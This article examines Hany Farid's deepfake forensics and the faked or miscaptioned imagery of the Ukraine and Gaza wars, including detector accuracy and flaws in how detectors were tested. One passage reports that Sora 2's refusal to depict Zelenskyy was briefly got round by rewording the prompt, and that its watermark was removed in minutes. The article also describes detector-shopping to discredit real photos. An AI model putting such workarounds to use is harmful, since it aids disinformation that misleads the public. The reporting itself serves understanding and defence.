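# Hany Farid on deepfakes and fabricated imagery in the Ukraine and Gaza wars

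## Farid's work and the Zelenskyy surrender video of March 2022

Hany Farid is an American computer scientist who works in digital forensics, the study of whether photographs, videos and sound recordings are authentic and, if not, how they were manipulated. Reporters have consulted him about pictures from the war in Ukraine since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, and from the war between Israel and Hamas since October 2023. His main argument is that a few fakes can do harm out of proportion to their number, because people who know that fakes exist start to doubt real evidence. He also argues that automatic detectors add to the confusion when used alone.

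Farid earned his doctorate at the University of Pennsylvania in 1997, joined Dartmouth College in 1999 and moved to the University of California, Berkeley, in 2019, so news stories from 2022 call him a Berkeley professor. He returned to Dartmouth in 2026. Dartmouth's *Hany Farid* (2013), a directory entry that the college updated in July 2026, lists him as Donald Knuth Professor of Computation and Just Communities. WBUR's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026), a radio interview from the same month, also introduces him as a Dartmouth professor.

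Farid also has a business interest in the subject as co-founder and chief science officer of GetReal Security (The Cairo Review, *Hany Farid*). The company sells governments and large firms tools for catching faked audio, video and images, and it had raised $17.5 million in equity by March 2025 (TechCrunch, *Has GetReal cracked the code on AI deepfakes?*, 2025). CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* (October 2026) gives his estimate that half of the widely viewed content on the internet is fake. His company gains customers if people believe this figure, which is a reason to look for other people's estimates as well, though not evidence that his is wrong.

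### Kinds of fake, and ways of checking

A deepfake is a video, image or recording made or altered with machine learning to show something that did not happen. The software may generate the whole picture or change part of a real one, for instance by putting a politician's face and voice onto another body. Pictures altered by hand in ordinary editing programs are fakes but not deepfakes.

A miscaptioned image is a real, unaltered image presented as showing another place, time or event. In February 2022 a photograph of Vitali Klitschko, the mayor of Kyiv, holding a machine gun spread on social media as a picture from the front line. It came from a training session in 2021, as Human Rights Watch's *Fake Video Calls Aim to Harm Ukraine Refugees* (2022) points out. According to Holroyd and Olorunselu's *Deepfake Zelenskyy surrender video is the 'first intentionally used' in Ukraine war* (2022),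 most of the false rumours in the first weeks of the invasion were of this kind.

The method of checking depends on the kind of fake. An AI-image detector is a program trained on real and generated images to estimate whether a new image came from AI. It cannot help with the Klitschko photograph, which is real; the way to check it is to search for earlier copies. Detectors also produce false positives, which are real images labeled as AI-generated, as happened with a photograph of a burned body from the Israel–Hamas war. Identity-based detection checks whether the person in a video moves and speaks like the person they appear to be. Farid helped build such a model for President Volodymyr Zelenskyy after the events below. Provenance data is signed information attached to a file that records where the file came from and how people edited it. Prebunking means warning the public about a false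 claim before it appears.

People who want to deny real evidence benefit from the public's knowledge that fakes exist, an advantage known as the liar's dividend. Two American law professors, Chesney and Citron (2018), named it in *Deep Fakes*, where they write that the technology makes it easier for liars "to avoid accountability for things that are in fact true". A politician caught on video can say that the video is fake. This requires only an audience that has heard of deepfakes. It takes no technical skill, and no deepfake of the politician has to exist. Human Rights Watch observed that in 2022 governments were already trying to discredit legitimate footage of abuses as fake.

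### The events of 16 March 2022

Ukraine expected the video. On 2 March, a week into the invasion, the country's Land Forces posted a warning on Facebook asking readers to imagine seeing Zelenskyy announce a surrender on television. The Center for Counteracting Disinformation, a government body, published almost the same text, which IMI's *Russia will use deep fake about Ukraine's capitulation* reproduces. The Center warned that such a fake would be almost indistinguishable from real footage and would be meant to sow panic and persuade troops to give up. The defence ministry's intelligence agency followed on 3 March with a statement joking that Ukrainians had "already stocked up on popcorn" for the Russian "masterpiece", as Balachuk (2022) reported in *Intelligence*.

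Thirteen days later, hackers broke into the television station Ukraine 24. Messages in Zelenskyy's name ran along the news ticker during a live broadcast, urging Ukrainians to stop fighting and hand over their weapons. According to the *Russian War Report* (2022) from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), the messages also claimed that Zelenskyy had tried to take Donbas, the eastern region partly under Russian control, had failed, and had fled Kyiv. The hackers also put a video on the station's website. According to Cluley's *Deepfake President Zelensky calls on Ukraine to surrender, as TV station hacked* (2022), it ran for about a minute and showed a Zelenskyy figure behind a podium, announcing that he had "decided to return Donbas" and that the army's defence had failed.

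A pro-Kremlin Telegram channel shared the video the same day. DFRLab found that the file's metadata gave a creation time two hours before the upload. That time is weak evidence of who made the fake or when, since it may only record when someone saved a copy. When the first reports came out, nobody had established who was responsible.

The video was less convincing than warnings of a near-perfect forgery had suggested. The lips matched the words passably, but the accent was wrong. The head was too big for the body, which was enough to expose the fake, according to Snopes' *Bad Deepfake of Zelenskyy Shared on Ukraine News Site in Reported Hack*. About three seconds in, the eyelids snapped shut and opened again unnaturally, according to Malwarebytes' *Deepfake Zelenskyy video surfaces on compromised websites* (2022), which also reported that researchers had traced the picture to two separate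 images, one for the face and one for the background. The staging was also wrong, because Zelenskyy had been recording informal clips and in this video he appeared to be giving a press conference.

Zelenskyy responded with a video within the day. He called the surrender message a childish provocation and said that if anyone should lay down arms, it was the Russian military, the Daily Dot reported. Ukraine 24 said it had been the victim of "enemy hackers". Meta removed the video from its platforms and alerted other companies. YouTube and Twitter also took it down, although Twitter let people post it to expose it. One copy on Twitter had by then drawn more than 120,000 views. Accounts on VKontakte, the Russian social network, kept amplifying the video and the ticker messages. A deepfake of Vladimir Putin announcing Russia's surrender also appeared that Wednesday, seemingly in retaliation. Holroyd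 and Olorunselu counted more than 50,000 views on one copy.

### Did the video fail?

Farid made two claims about the video to the American broadcaster NPR, whose story survives as Michigan Public's *Deepfake video of Zelenskyy could be 'tip of the iceberg'*. One was a forecast. This was the first such fake that "really got some legs", Farid said, and he suspected that it was "the tip of the iceberg". He had been worrying along these lines for some time: in a 2020 webinar he had used the example of a fake video of a country launching a nuclear attack, which would leave technology companies only minutes to react, according to the Counter Extremism Project's *Deepfake May Be “Tip Of The Iceberg” In Russia’s Disinformation Campaign*. (Farid is a senior adviser to that organisation.)

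Farid also told NPR that the video "casts a shadow on all content", so the next time Zelenskyy went on television, some viewers might wonder whether the broadcast was real.

Many people drew the opposite lesson. They thought the deception failed because the fake was crude, Ukraine had prebunked it, and Zelenskyy could answer at once on channels everyone knew were his. Hetzner and Kahn (2022), in *Volodymyr Zelenskyy slams 'childish' viral deepfake*, wrote that the video fooled no one. They quoted Shane Huntley, the director of Google's Threat Analysis Group, who thought it might show that people are "pretty aware of how easy it is to fake videos". Sam Gregory, then programme director of the human rights group Witness, praised Ukraine's "masterful job" of prebunking and rebuttal and said that deepfakes had not been the main problem in the invasion.

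As an account of what happened in Ukraine that day, this seems right to me-too-cautious readers and enthusiasts alike only in part.

 

This explanation accounts well for the video's failure with Ukrainian troops, but the evidence doesn't support the claim that it "fooled no one." Nobody had measured how many people believed the video, and DFRLab found Russian commenters who thought Zelenskyy had posted it himself in desperation and then backed out. David Nemer, a media scholar interviewed in the University of Virginia's *Q&A*, pointed out that the video was easy to debunk for people abroad, who had steady internet connections and many sources to compare, which Ukrainians and Russians often lacked.

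Even if the video failed to deceive people, Farid's claim about doubt largely holds, because a fake that fools nobody can still remind people that presidents can be faked. Huntley's remark supports both points, since liars can exploit the same public awareness that protects people from a false surrender.

There is some evidence that such doubt appeared. Twomey, Ching and colleagues (2023), in *Do deepfake videos undermine our epistemic trust?*, sorted tweets about deepfakes in the Russian-Ukrainian war by theme. Some people claimed that real videos were fake, and some lost faith in all footage from the conflict, as the researchers explained in The Conversation's *Deepfakes in warfare*. A few endorsed theories that world leaders had died and been replaced by deepfakes. Farid had predicted this kind of doubt. A thematic analysis can show that it exists but not how common it is, and people who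 tweet about deepfakes are not representative of the public.

Gregory praised Ukraine's response but did not think it would work everywhere. He told NPR that elsewhere a fake might be just good enough to leave room for doubt, in circumstances where it is "not so easy to challenge it directly". A local official or a witness to an atrocity has none of the advantages Zelenskyy had, which were a government to issue the warning, a large following and journalists waiting for his denial. Ukraine was also lucky that the lie was predictable, which allowed it to tell people in advance to disbelieve any surrender, without asking them to examine a video for flaws.

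The video's crudeness was the least durable of the three protections. Hetzner and Kahn estimated in 2022 that perhaps a few dozen people in the world could make a truly convincing deepfake. In the same article, John Scott-Railton of the Citizen Lab, a research group that studies digital threats, warned against assuming that fake surrenders would always be so badly made. In July 2026, Farid told WBUR that he no longer trusted his own eyes to verify an image or video.

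### The fake Klitschko

Three months after the Zelenskyy video, several European mayors held video calls with someone they took for Klitschko. Michael Ludwig of Vienna noticed nothing and issued a press release about the call, with photographs. José Luis Martínez-Almeida of Madrid became suspicious and hung up after a few minutes. Franziska Giffey of Berlin stayed on the call for about half an hour. The caller had asked to speak Russian through an interpreter, although Klitschko speaks fluent German. The caller then asked for help sending Ukrainian men home to fight and organising a gay pride parade in Kyiv. These details come from Meyer (2022), *A faked version of Kyiv leader Klitschko fooled mayors across Europe*.

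Giffey's office announced the same day that the call was "apparently" a deepfake. DW's *Vitali Klitschko fake tricks Berlin mayor* (2022) quotes the office's reasoning, which was that nothing had suggested the person on the screen wasn't real. The journalist Daniel Laufer found evidence that the callers had used real footage of Klitschko. He compared five published images of the calls with an interview that Klitschko had given in April, available on YouTube, and they matched it frame for frame, down to the facial expressions and the background. He also saw none of the smudges that face-swapping software tends to leave around a moving head. Laufer suggested that the callers had cut the interview into snippets and reassembled them live, leaving the mayors to blame any jumps on a bad connection. Florian Gallwitz, a professor of computer science, agreed that this was no proper deepfake, and suspected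 that the talk of deepfakes served to hide how clumsy the trick had been.

Five stills are too few to establish what happened throughout a half-hour call, and Meyer was careful to leave the question open. Still, the match is hard to explain if software was generating the face. The interpreter would also have made the trick easier, as the Duitsland Instituut, a Dutch centre for the study of Germany, noted when it reported an analysis that called the video a "cheapfake". Two Russian comedians known as Vovan and Lexus soon claimed responsibility. That July, a German television programme examined their ties to the Russian state with an analyst from ISD, the think tank that published *Vovan and Lexus* (2022).

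The deepfake label persisted anyway. OECD's *Deepfake Klitschko Impersonation Deceives European Mayors* (2022), an entry in a database of AI incidents, attributes the calls to "AI-powered deepfake technology". In the abstract of a later talk, *Combatting Deep Fakes*, Farid likewise says that the mayors of Berlin, Madrid and Vienna spoke with a "deep-fake version" of Klitschko, and he cites the calls alongside the Zelenskyy video as examples of what synthetic media can do. If Laufer is right, the calls passed off real footage from April as a live conversation in June, so they were closer to a miscaptioned image and are not examples of synthetic media.

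The mistake matters because it points people to the wrong defence. Software that looks for generated faces would have found a genuine one, and a check of whether the man on screen moved like Klitschko would probably have passed the video too. In Madrid and Budapest, the weak point was the invitation, which came from a spoofed email address. A phone call to Kyiv's city hall could have exposed it before the video call.

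## The model Farid built to recognise the real Zelenskyy

Three months after the surrender video, Farid and Matyáš Boháček, then at a secondary school in Prague, described software meant to detect future deepfakes of Zelenskyy. In *Protecting President Zelenskyy Against Deep Fakes*, Boháček and Farid (2022) used more than eight hours of authentic footage to model how the president moves while speaking.

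Boháček and Farid sort existing detection methods into three families. One is learning-based detectors, which train on large collections of real and fake videos to learn what distinguishes them. These detectors can find traces that people can't see, but they often fail on kinds of fake missing from their training data. Resizing or re-encoding a video may also defeat them. In the Deepfake Detection Challenge of 2019–2020, 2,116 teams competed for a million dollars in prizes, and the best detector was right about only 65% of new videos, where guessing would have scored 50%.

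Artifact-based detectors look for a particular flaw that a researcher has noticed. One early detector checked for blinking, because people in face-swap videos rarely blinked. Agarwal, Farid and colleagues (2019) recount in *Protecting World Leaders Against Deep Fakes* that the next generation of face-swapping software added blinking soon after that detector was published.

The third family, identity-based detection, works on many kinds of deepfake and survives re-encoding better because it relies on coarse movements rather than fine pixel detail. But each person needs their own model, built from hours of footage. That rules it out for most people, but not for a president whose speeches are widely available on YouTube.

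### How the model works

The researchers downloaded 506 minutes of video of Zelenskyy in four settings: press briefings (207 minutes), an armchair (161), public addresses (91) and a bunker (47). They cut the footage into 10-second clips. Tracking software then measured 20 features of the face and head in every frame. Sixteen are the strengths of muscle movements, such as raising the inner brow, and the other four are two directions of head rotation and the width and height of the mouth. A second program recorded the horizontal and vertical positions of both shoulders, elbows and wrists, giving 12 gestural features.

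The model relies on correlations between movements. Everyone nods and lifts their arms, so measuring each movement separately does little to identify the speaker. For every pair of features, the model calculates how closely the two rise and fall together during the clip. Barack Obama, for example, tends to tilt his head up when he smiles and down when he frowns. Agarwal and colleagues had already used such correlations for five American politicians, but only for the face and head. The 32 features form (32 × 31)/2 = 496 pairs, so each clip becomes a list of 496 numbers.

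The last step is a one-class classifier, a program that learns from examples of only one category. It draws a boundary around the authentic Zelenskyy clips and rejects any clip that falls outside it. Because it never trains on fakes, it isn't limited to detecting those made with a particular method.

| Share of 10-second clips classified correctly (%) | Real Zelenskyy | Lip-sync fakes | March 2022 video |
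|---|---|---|---|
| Face only | 94.7 | 17.4 | 83.9 |
| Gesture only | 95.0 | 12.1 | 33.3 |
| Face and gesture | 97.1 | 94.9 | 100.0 |
| Winner of the Deepfake Detection Challenge | 93.5 | 13.3 | 1.7 |

In a lip-sync fake, software alters the mouth in a genuine video to fit a new soundtrack and leaves the rest alone. The lip-sync column is surprising because the model caught fewer than a fifth of these clips using face or gesture alone, but nearly all of them using both.

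The combined model may have done better because only it had correlations between the face and the gestures. Of the 496 correlations, 240 link a facial feature with a gestural one, including every link between the false mouth and the real arms. The gesture-only model had only the 66 correlations between gestural features, all measured on Zelenskyy's real arms. The face-only model had the 190 between facial features, many of them between parts of the face that the forger never touched. The researchers had also set the combined model to accept 99% of the real training clips, against 95% for the other two. A more lenient setting should let more fakes through, so it can't explain the improvement.

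This explanation is plausible but unproven. When Boháček and Farid ranked the pairs by how much they helped, eight of the top 20 linked the face or head with the arms, but none of these involved the mouth. The top three linked nodding with the height of an elbow or wrist, and a lip-sync fake leaves both unchanged. The ranking probably reflects what distinguishes Zelenskyy from other people, who appeared in most of the test clips.

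### Problems with the test

The one-minute March video was the only real-world deepfake in the test. A score of 100% therefore means that the model rejected every clip from one crude video. The three lip-sync fakes, which the company Colossyan made for the study, added two minutes. The other "fakes" were over 100 minutes of real videos of other people, including Joe Biden, Angela Merkel and Vladimir Putin.

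There is a good argument for using such stand-ins, because in many deepfakes another person supplies the movements, and a fake Zelenskyy driven by an actor should move like the actor. But an actor might try to imitate Zelenskyy's movements, which Biden doesn't. Agarwal and colleagues set a harder test in 2019 by including comedians who impersonate the politicians, while the Zelenskyy study included no impersonators. Boháček and Farid also concede that their comparison with the challenge winner is "not entirely fair", since that program has to work for everybody.

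The larger problem is the clip count. The preprint describes the 10-second clips as overlapping by 5 seconds. If a new clip started every 5 seconds, 506 minutes of video would yield about 6,000 clips, but Boháček and Farid report 157,752. They probably confused seconds with frames. Agarwal and colleagues moved their window five frames at a time in video with 30 frames per second, so a new clip started every sixth of a second. At that rate, 506 minutes would yield about 182,000 clips. Boháček and Farid discarded some footage in which the camera moved, which may explain their lower count.

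Neighbouring clips would then share more than 98% of their footage. The researchers put a random 80% of the clips into the training set and tested on the rest. With this split, each test clip has a 96% chance of having at least one of its two immediate neighbours in the training set, so the model would mostly be tested on footage it had already seen in training.

This matters most for the 97.1% result on real Zelenskyy, because a classifier could reach that figure by learning the chairs, camera angles and moods of particular recordings instead of his mannerisms. Such a classifier would accept near-copies of its training clips and reject everything else, including a genuine speech from the following week. It would also do very well on fakes, because it would reject them too. To rule this out, the researchers could have held back whole videos for testing, or trained on three settings and tested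 on the fourth. They had reason to do so, since they warn in the same preprint that mannerisms may not carry over from a formal address to an unscripted interview.

A false positive on a real broadcast would add to the doubt that Farid worries about. Even if the 97.1% figure is accurate, the model would reject one or two of the 60 ten-second clips in a genuine ten-minute address.

Boháček and Farid published a fuller version in PNAS in November 2022. *Protecting world leaders against deep fakes using facial, gestural, and vocal mannerisms* added eight measurements of the voice, which raised the number of correlations to 780. The full model rejected every clip in every set of fakes and stand-ins, even when set to accept 99.9% of real clips. If that acceptance rate holds for new recordings, a real ten-minute address would rarely set off a false alarm.

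The journal paper doesn't show that it does. It gives the overlap as a sixth of a second, which fits the clip count if it means the gap between the starts of neighbouring clips. It also adds a separate validation set for choosing the threshold. But the researchers still assigned clips to the three sets at random, so near-duplicates still end up in different sets. The March video is again the only real-world fake.

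The most distinctive pair of features in the paper came from Zelenskyy's habit of gesturing with his left arm while his right hangs at his side. That habit could easily change when he sits down or holds a microphone, which is one reason new recordings matter.

Farid intended the model to assist people rather than give verdicts alone. He told New Scientist, in remarks that Nordot carried, that he always imagined "humans in the loop", such as reporters or intelligence analysts. The model can point to the habit missing from a suspect video. Boháček and Farid kept the trained model from the public to slow down forgers, but offered it to news organisations, government agencies and researchers.

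### The forecast and the newer tests

The preprint said the combination of face and gesture should "prove reliable for at least a few years". Developers of deepfake software were concentrating on faces and voices, and hands looked hard to synthesise. The journal paper added that generators produced only one frame or a few at a time, so they could not reproduce habits that unfold over ten seconds. Siwei Lyu, a former doctoral student of Farid's, agreed about the hands, saying he had not seen "a single example" of software that made realistic ones, according to the University at Buffalo's *Siwei Lyu quoted about new deepfake detector*.

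Those reasons held for about three years, until OpenAI released Sora 2 in September 2025. Sora 2 turns a short text description into a 10-second scene with sound and whole bodies. The Zelenskyy model might still work on such a video, but those reasons no longer justify assuming that it would. There seems to be no published test of the model on newer fakes, so the best evidence comes from other identity-based detectors.

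*ExposeAnyone* (Shiohara, Yamasaki and Golyanik, 2026) describes an identity-based detector that learns how a person's face moves with the sounds they make. It was tested on Sora 2 videos of three people, with 12 real and 12 fake videos of each. Its average AUC was 94.4, compared with 52.6 for an older identity-based detector. AUC is the percentage chance that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random real video, so 50 is no better than guessing. The result suggests that the approach can work against new generators, though a particular detector may fail, and 36 fakes are too few to show how often. The detector used about five minutes of reference video per person, whereas Boháček and Farid needed eight hours. *Guard Me If You Know Me* (2025) describes a method for still images that needs only a few reference photographs.

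Lip-sync fakes remain difficult to detect. Affatato, Mandelli and colleagues (2026), in *MOTIF*, compared three identity-based detectors on four collections of deepfakes. On the lip-sync videos in one collection, the detectors scored between 52.8 and 63.7. Their own detector scored 97.2 on the lip-sync fakes in another collection, although the same software had made both sets, so a good result on one benchmark is weak evidence of how a detector will do on another.

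Their experiments also suggest that such detectors may rely largely on face shape. A version that used only shape measurements scored 90.4, against 90.6 for one that also used expression and head movement. Relying on shape would help explain the trouble with lip-sync fakes, which show the real person's face. However, Affatato and colleagues suspect that their shape measurements also capture some movement.

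Boháček and Farid's claim about re-encoding has better support. After heavy compression of the kind video platforms apply, the new detector lost 4.6 points, while general detectors lost an average of 24.6. However, neither of these 2026 studies measured arms or hands, which produced the jump from 17.4% to 94.9% in the original work.

Farid has since tried to detect fakes without building a model for each person, a requirement that Norman and Farid (2025) call "unlikely to scale" in *Detecting Deepfake Talking Heads from Facial Biometric Anomalies*. Their method compares the face in each frame with the face in every other frame of the same video, because a swapped face tends to vary too much or too little. It needs no reference footage, and its accuracy was about 96.6% on the type of face swap it was trained on. Accuracy fell to 71.6% when they cut the video's bitrate to three-quarters, and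 to 48.3% on a different collection. Retraining on examples of each problem restored accuracy, but the method then depends on being trained on the right fakes beforehand, a weakness that identity-based detection was supposed to avoid.

### The soldiers near Pokrovsk

In November 2025, as Russian forces closed in on the eastern Ukrainian city of Pokrovsk, dozens of AI-generated videos showed Ukrainian soldiers surrendering or weeping on the way to the front. The videos drew millions of views, according to Prothom Alo's *As Ukraine battles for key city, pro-Russian accounts wage AI war*. TikTok deleted the accounts that seemed to be behind them, but copies soon circulated in Greek, Polish, French and other languages.

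A model of Zelenskyy or anyone else can't help with these videos, because identity-based detection needs a claim about who is on screen. Most of the soldiers didn't correspond to any real person, though a few had real people's faces. One of the weeping men looked like Alexei Gubanov, an exiled Russian YouTuber, who said that many people had believed the video. But nobody had presented the soldier as Gubanov, so there was no claimed identity to check.

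Ordinary details showed that the videos were fake. In *Sora Videos Of Ukrainian Soldiers Surrendering In Pokrovsk*, Malashenko (2025) examined three clips from a post claiming that thousands of troops were surrendering. The clips carried Sora's watermark, some of the men had no faces, and one wore a Ukrainian flag upside down. In another viral video, a sobbing conscript said he was 23, but DW's *Videos of crying Ukrainian soldiers are fake* (2025) points out that Ukraine's minimum conscription age is 25. That video was still circulating the following August, according to Lead Stories' *Video Does NOT Show Real Ukrainian Soldier Crying And Begging For Help* (2026).

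The rules that companies place on their generators also push forgers towards inventing people rather than impersonating leaders. Rubinson and Chomnalez (2025), in *OpenAI's Sora*, found that Sora 2 refused prompts that named Zelenskyy. Asking for "Ukraine's wartime chief" produced a lookalike on 10 October, but the same prompt failed five days later. Sora 2 did produce videos for 16 of 20 false news claims that did not centre on named officials, and a free online tool removed the watermark in about four minutes. An invented army private is easier to generate than a president, and there are no old speeches to check him against.

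Forgers still impersonate real people. In August 2026, pro-Kremlin channels spread deepfakes of two Ukrainian lawmakers calling for surrender, which drew about 130,000 views, according to gen-ai.news' *Pro-Kremlin deepfakes put surrender rhetoric in the mouths of Ukrainian lawmakers* (2026). Deepfakes like these are the best case for the newer detectors, since a legislator is likely to have minutes of authentic footage online even if nobody has collected eight hours of it.

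But the invented soldiers have had larger audiences. One, who complained in May 2026 that politicians were building houses on the French Riviera, drew more than 915,000 views, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia is building fake Ukrainians* (2026). By November 2026 the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, had identified 35 probable AI fakes from Russian units and military bloggers, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian military generates AI deepfakes to claim territorial gains in Ukraine* (2026). In one, a soldier waves a Russian flag from a ruined building in Dobropillya, a town that Ukraine still held. The lie was about who controlled the town, so the soldier's identity was irrelevant. An investigator spotted the fake because the flag was suddenly attached to the pole by its opposite edge.

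## Gaza: fakes, false captions and a real photograph called fake

A month after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, the war had not brought a flood of AI fakes, according to DW's *Fact check* (2023). Many observers had expected one because almost anyone could now make a photorealistic picture by typing a sentence, which had not been possible when the Zelenskyy video appeared. An analyst at the European Digital Media Observatory told DW that there were some AI images, but few compared with the old pictures and videos that people were passing off as new.

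Most of the fakes appealed to pity or to patriotism. One showed a father and five children in front of rubble, with merged hands and the wrong number of fingers. Another, which a Bulgarian online newspaper ran without a label, showed soldiers carrying Israeli flags through a ruined but oddly clean street. The New York Times story *A.I. Muddies Israel-Hamas War in Unexpected Way* (Hsu and Thompson, 2023) describes a post with 1.8 million views that claimed to show football fans in Madrid holding an enormous Palestinian flag, though the fans' bodies were distorted. A Hamas-linked account shared a picture of a tent camp for displaced Israelis in which the Israeli flag had two stars instead of one.

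Miscaptioned footage was far more common. A video said to show a dust-covered boy in Gaza crying for his sisters came from Syria and was nearly ten years old, The Japan Times (2023) reported. Some supposed combat footage came from Arma 3, a 2013 computer game, according to Axios' *Video game footage used to spread misinformation about Israel-Hamas war* (2023). Mike Caulfield, a researcher at the University of Washington, told Poynter (2023) that people document wars so thoroughly that "there's really no need to create something new".

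Farid mentioned such material at least once, when he listed "things from video games" among the fakes in an interview for KTVU's *Misinformation is another weapon in Israel-Hamas war, experts say*. But he didn't think the importance of AI fakes depended only on their number. He told DW that two images could reach hundreds of millions of people. His argument to Hsu and Thompson, that "it just takes a few, and then you poison the well", was instead about doubt cast on real pictures.

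Bloomberg reporters (2023) used Farid's detection software to identify five deepfakes on X. Only one carried a label, although X banned misleading synthetic media. Farid said he was getting daily requests to check images, and that he saw the problem more as "an information pollution issue" than as one of volume. Five images are too few to estimate how often X missed fakes. Bloomberg also relied on an automatic detector to identify them, and Farid says nobody should rely on one without other checks.

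### The photograph of a burned body

The case that best fits Farid's argument involved a real photograph and began with a claim nobody could confirm. On 10 October, a reporter for the Israeli channel i24NEWS reported that some soldiers at Kfar Aza, a kibbutz near Gaza, said they had found beheaded babies. The reporter also spoke of about 40 babies and young children taken out on gurneys. Social media users combined the two claims into "40 beheaded babies", and the Israeli government's X account wrote of "40 babies murdered" in the kibbutz. Social security data later showed that the youngest of the 46 civilians killed there was 14, according to Al-Monitor's *Israel social security data reveals true picture of Oct 7 deaths* (2023).

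On 11 October, a spokesperson for Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu repeated the beheading story, and President Joe Biden said he had seen photographs. Both governments then said they could not confirm the story. The next day, amid accusations of propaganda, Netanyahu's office posted three photographs on X that it said showed babies killed by Hamas. The Anti-Defamation League's article *Generative Artificial Intelligence (GAI)* gives this order of events.

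The conservative American commentator Ben Shapiro shared one of the photographs, which showed a charred body. That afternoon Jackson Hinkle, a critic of Israel with more than half a million followers, posted a screenshot in which AI or Not, a free AI-image detector, labelled the photograph as AI-generated. Hinkle's post drew more than 21 million views before it came down. A YouTuber, James Klüg, posted a screenshot in which the same detector gave the opposite result. Klüg's post had 156,000 views when ADL counted.

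Both screenshots may have been genuine. ADL's researchers ran two copies of the photograph through AI or Not, which labelled the one from Netanyahu's X account as AI-generated and one from a Google image search as human-made. Compression or editing of the files probably caused the difference.

The company then changed its finding to "inconclusive". *Generative AI and misinformation on the Israel-Hamas digital frontline* (Hnatiuk, 2023) quotes its statement on X that someone had compressed the photograph and blurred a name tag. The company also refined the detector, and when DW tested the photograph in November, AI or Not no longer labelled it AI-generated.

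A user of the message board 4chan had posted a picture with a puppy in place of the body, claiming that this was the original and that Israel had altered it. Hnatiuk reports that Farid's team examined both pictures and concluded that the one with the puppy was generated.

### What Farid checked, and what he couldn't say

Farid told 404 Media, an American technology news site, that he looked at straight lines and regular objects, which image generators of the time drew badly. In this photograph, a table leg and its screw looked right.

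He also checked the shadows that an overhead light cast from a man's fingers, a white sheet and what appeared to be a gurney, and found them consistent with one another. In a real scene, the position of the light determines where every shadow falls. That consistency is hard for an image generator to produce by accident, and it may instead create shadows that look plausible individually but don't fit together.

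Farid found none of the usual artifacts of AI images either. Finally, he ran the photograph through his own classifiers, which he had trained on real and generated images, and they classified it as real. Four other detectors that 404 Media tried gave the same result.

These checks are more convincing together than any one alone, and Farid made the same point about the classifiers. But the visual checks relied on mistakes that generators still made in October 2023. A picture from a generator that draws screws and shadows correctly would pass them, so the same inspection would prove much less about a picture made in 2026.

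Farid judged that AI had not made any part of the photograph, but he could not say when it was taken or what it showed. "It's not obvious that's a person," he said, adding that this was a question for a coroner. Bloomberg's summary, that Farid "maintains that the picture is real", leaves out this limit. A real photograph can still have a false caption, and analysing its pixels cannot establish a date or a cause of death.

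It is harder to judge how much of the disbelief came from AI. The Israeli government had just spread a claim that it couldn't confirm, so its critics had a reason to distrust its next post even if they had never heard of image generators. AI let them make a specific accusation, and the detector's result looked like technical proof of it. Farid told KTVU that people ended up arguing about whether the pictures were real instead of discussing what was in them.

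The accusation also persisted after the correction. The OECD's *AI-Generated Image Shared as War Propaganda in Israel-Hamas Conflict* (2023), an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes the photograph as AI-generated and "confirmed as fake by detection tools". AI wrote that summary, which carries a notice that it is not the OECD's official view.

### Why one click is not enough

Farid said the detectors added "a second level of disinformation". He told 404 Media that dozens of them were available and that they contradicted one another. They gave no reasons for their answers, were about 90% accurate at best, and did worse on unfamiliar or low-resolution pictures.

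Even 90% accuracy is less useful than it sounds when most images are real. Suppose 50 of 1,000 war images are fake, and a detector is right about 90% of the fakes and 90% of the real images. It will flag 45 fakes and 95 real images, so about two-thirds of its flags will be wrong.

The result depends heavily on how common fakes are. If half of the 1,000 images were fake, the same detector would flag 450 fakes and 50 real images, so nine flags in ten would be right. Farid told KTVU that even a 1% share of fakes would poison everything. At that rate, the detector would flag 9 fakes and 99 real images.

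Someone who wants to discredit a real photograph can also try several detectors until one flags it as fake, then share a screenshot of that result. If five such detectors made their mistakes independently, at least one would flag any given real photograph 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵).

Anatoly Kvitnitsky, the chief executive of AI or Not, told Hsu and Thompson that the company had asked itself, "are we causing more confusion, more chaos?" It decided to keep the service running because it was trying to do good, and said it was working on showing users which parts of a picture looked suspicious. Its website already warned that results might be inaccurate, but a screenshot of a result doesn't show that warning.

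A month before the war, Bellingcat's *Testing AI or Not* (2023) reported that the detector had recognised all 100 images the group had made with Midjourney. It was weaker on striking photographs, mislabelling six of 20 that had done well in a Canadian competition.

Bellingcat's results cast some doubt on compression as the explanation for the October error. When the testers compressed ten of the Midjourney images, AI or Not labelled seven of them as real. It labelled none of seven compressed real photographs as AI-generated, though its result for one was inconclusive. Compression therefore seemed to make the detector more likely to label images real, whereas it had labelled the real photograph of the burned body as AI-generated. But the sample is tiny, and the blurred name tag may have mattered more than compression.

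### The detectors in 2026

A newer test used photographs from the war between the United States and Iran. In *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026) took 15 authentic images from sources such as Reuters and the Associated Press and used AI to make two more versions of each. One version improved the lighting and blurred the background, and the other changed the meaning, for example by adding a missile hitting a ship. They ran all 45 images through the free or cheapest version of each of five detectors.

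| Images labelled AI-generated, out of 15 | Real | Lightly retouched | Meaning changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScamAI | 6 | 14 | 12 |
| ZeroGPT | 3 | 12 | 14 |
| AI or Not | 1 | 13 | 15 |
| Hive | 0 | 4 | 9 or 11 |
| Sightengine | 0 | 4 | 5 |

(Blachez and colleagues write that Hive caught nine of the heavily altered images but give the rate as 73.33%, which would be 11. The counts for retouched images come from their rounded percentages.)

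The detectors made ten mistakes in 75 attempts on real photographs, an error rate of 13%, which is close to what Farid's 2023 estimate would predict. At least six of the 15 real photographs got a false label from at least one detector, and anyone trying to discredit those photographs could have posted a screenshot of that result.

Hive and Sightengine labeled none of the 15 real photographs as fake, but they missed more of the altered pictures than the other detectors. A perfect score on 15 photographs doesn't prove much, because a detector that mislabels 18% of real images would still get all 15 right about one time in 20. During the same war, Netanyahu posted a video of himself in a café to show that he was alive, and social media users shared a Hive result that gave a 96.9% probability that the video was AI-generated. Other pictures of the café confirmed that the video was authentic. A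 filter or light edit had apparently blurred the background.

AI or Not did best overall on the real and heavily altered images. But if it caught all 50 fakes in the invented example and mislabelled one in 15 real images, it would also flag about 63 real photographs as fake.

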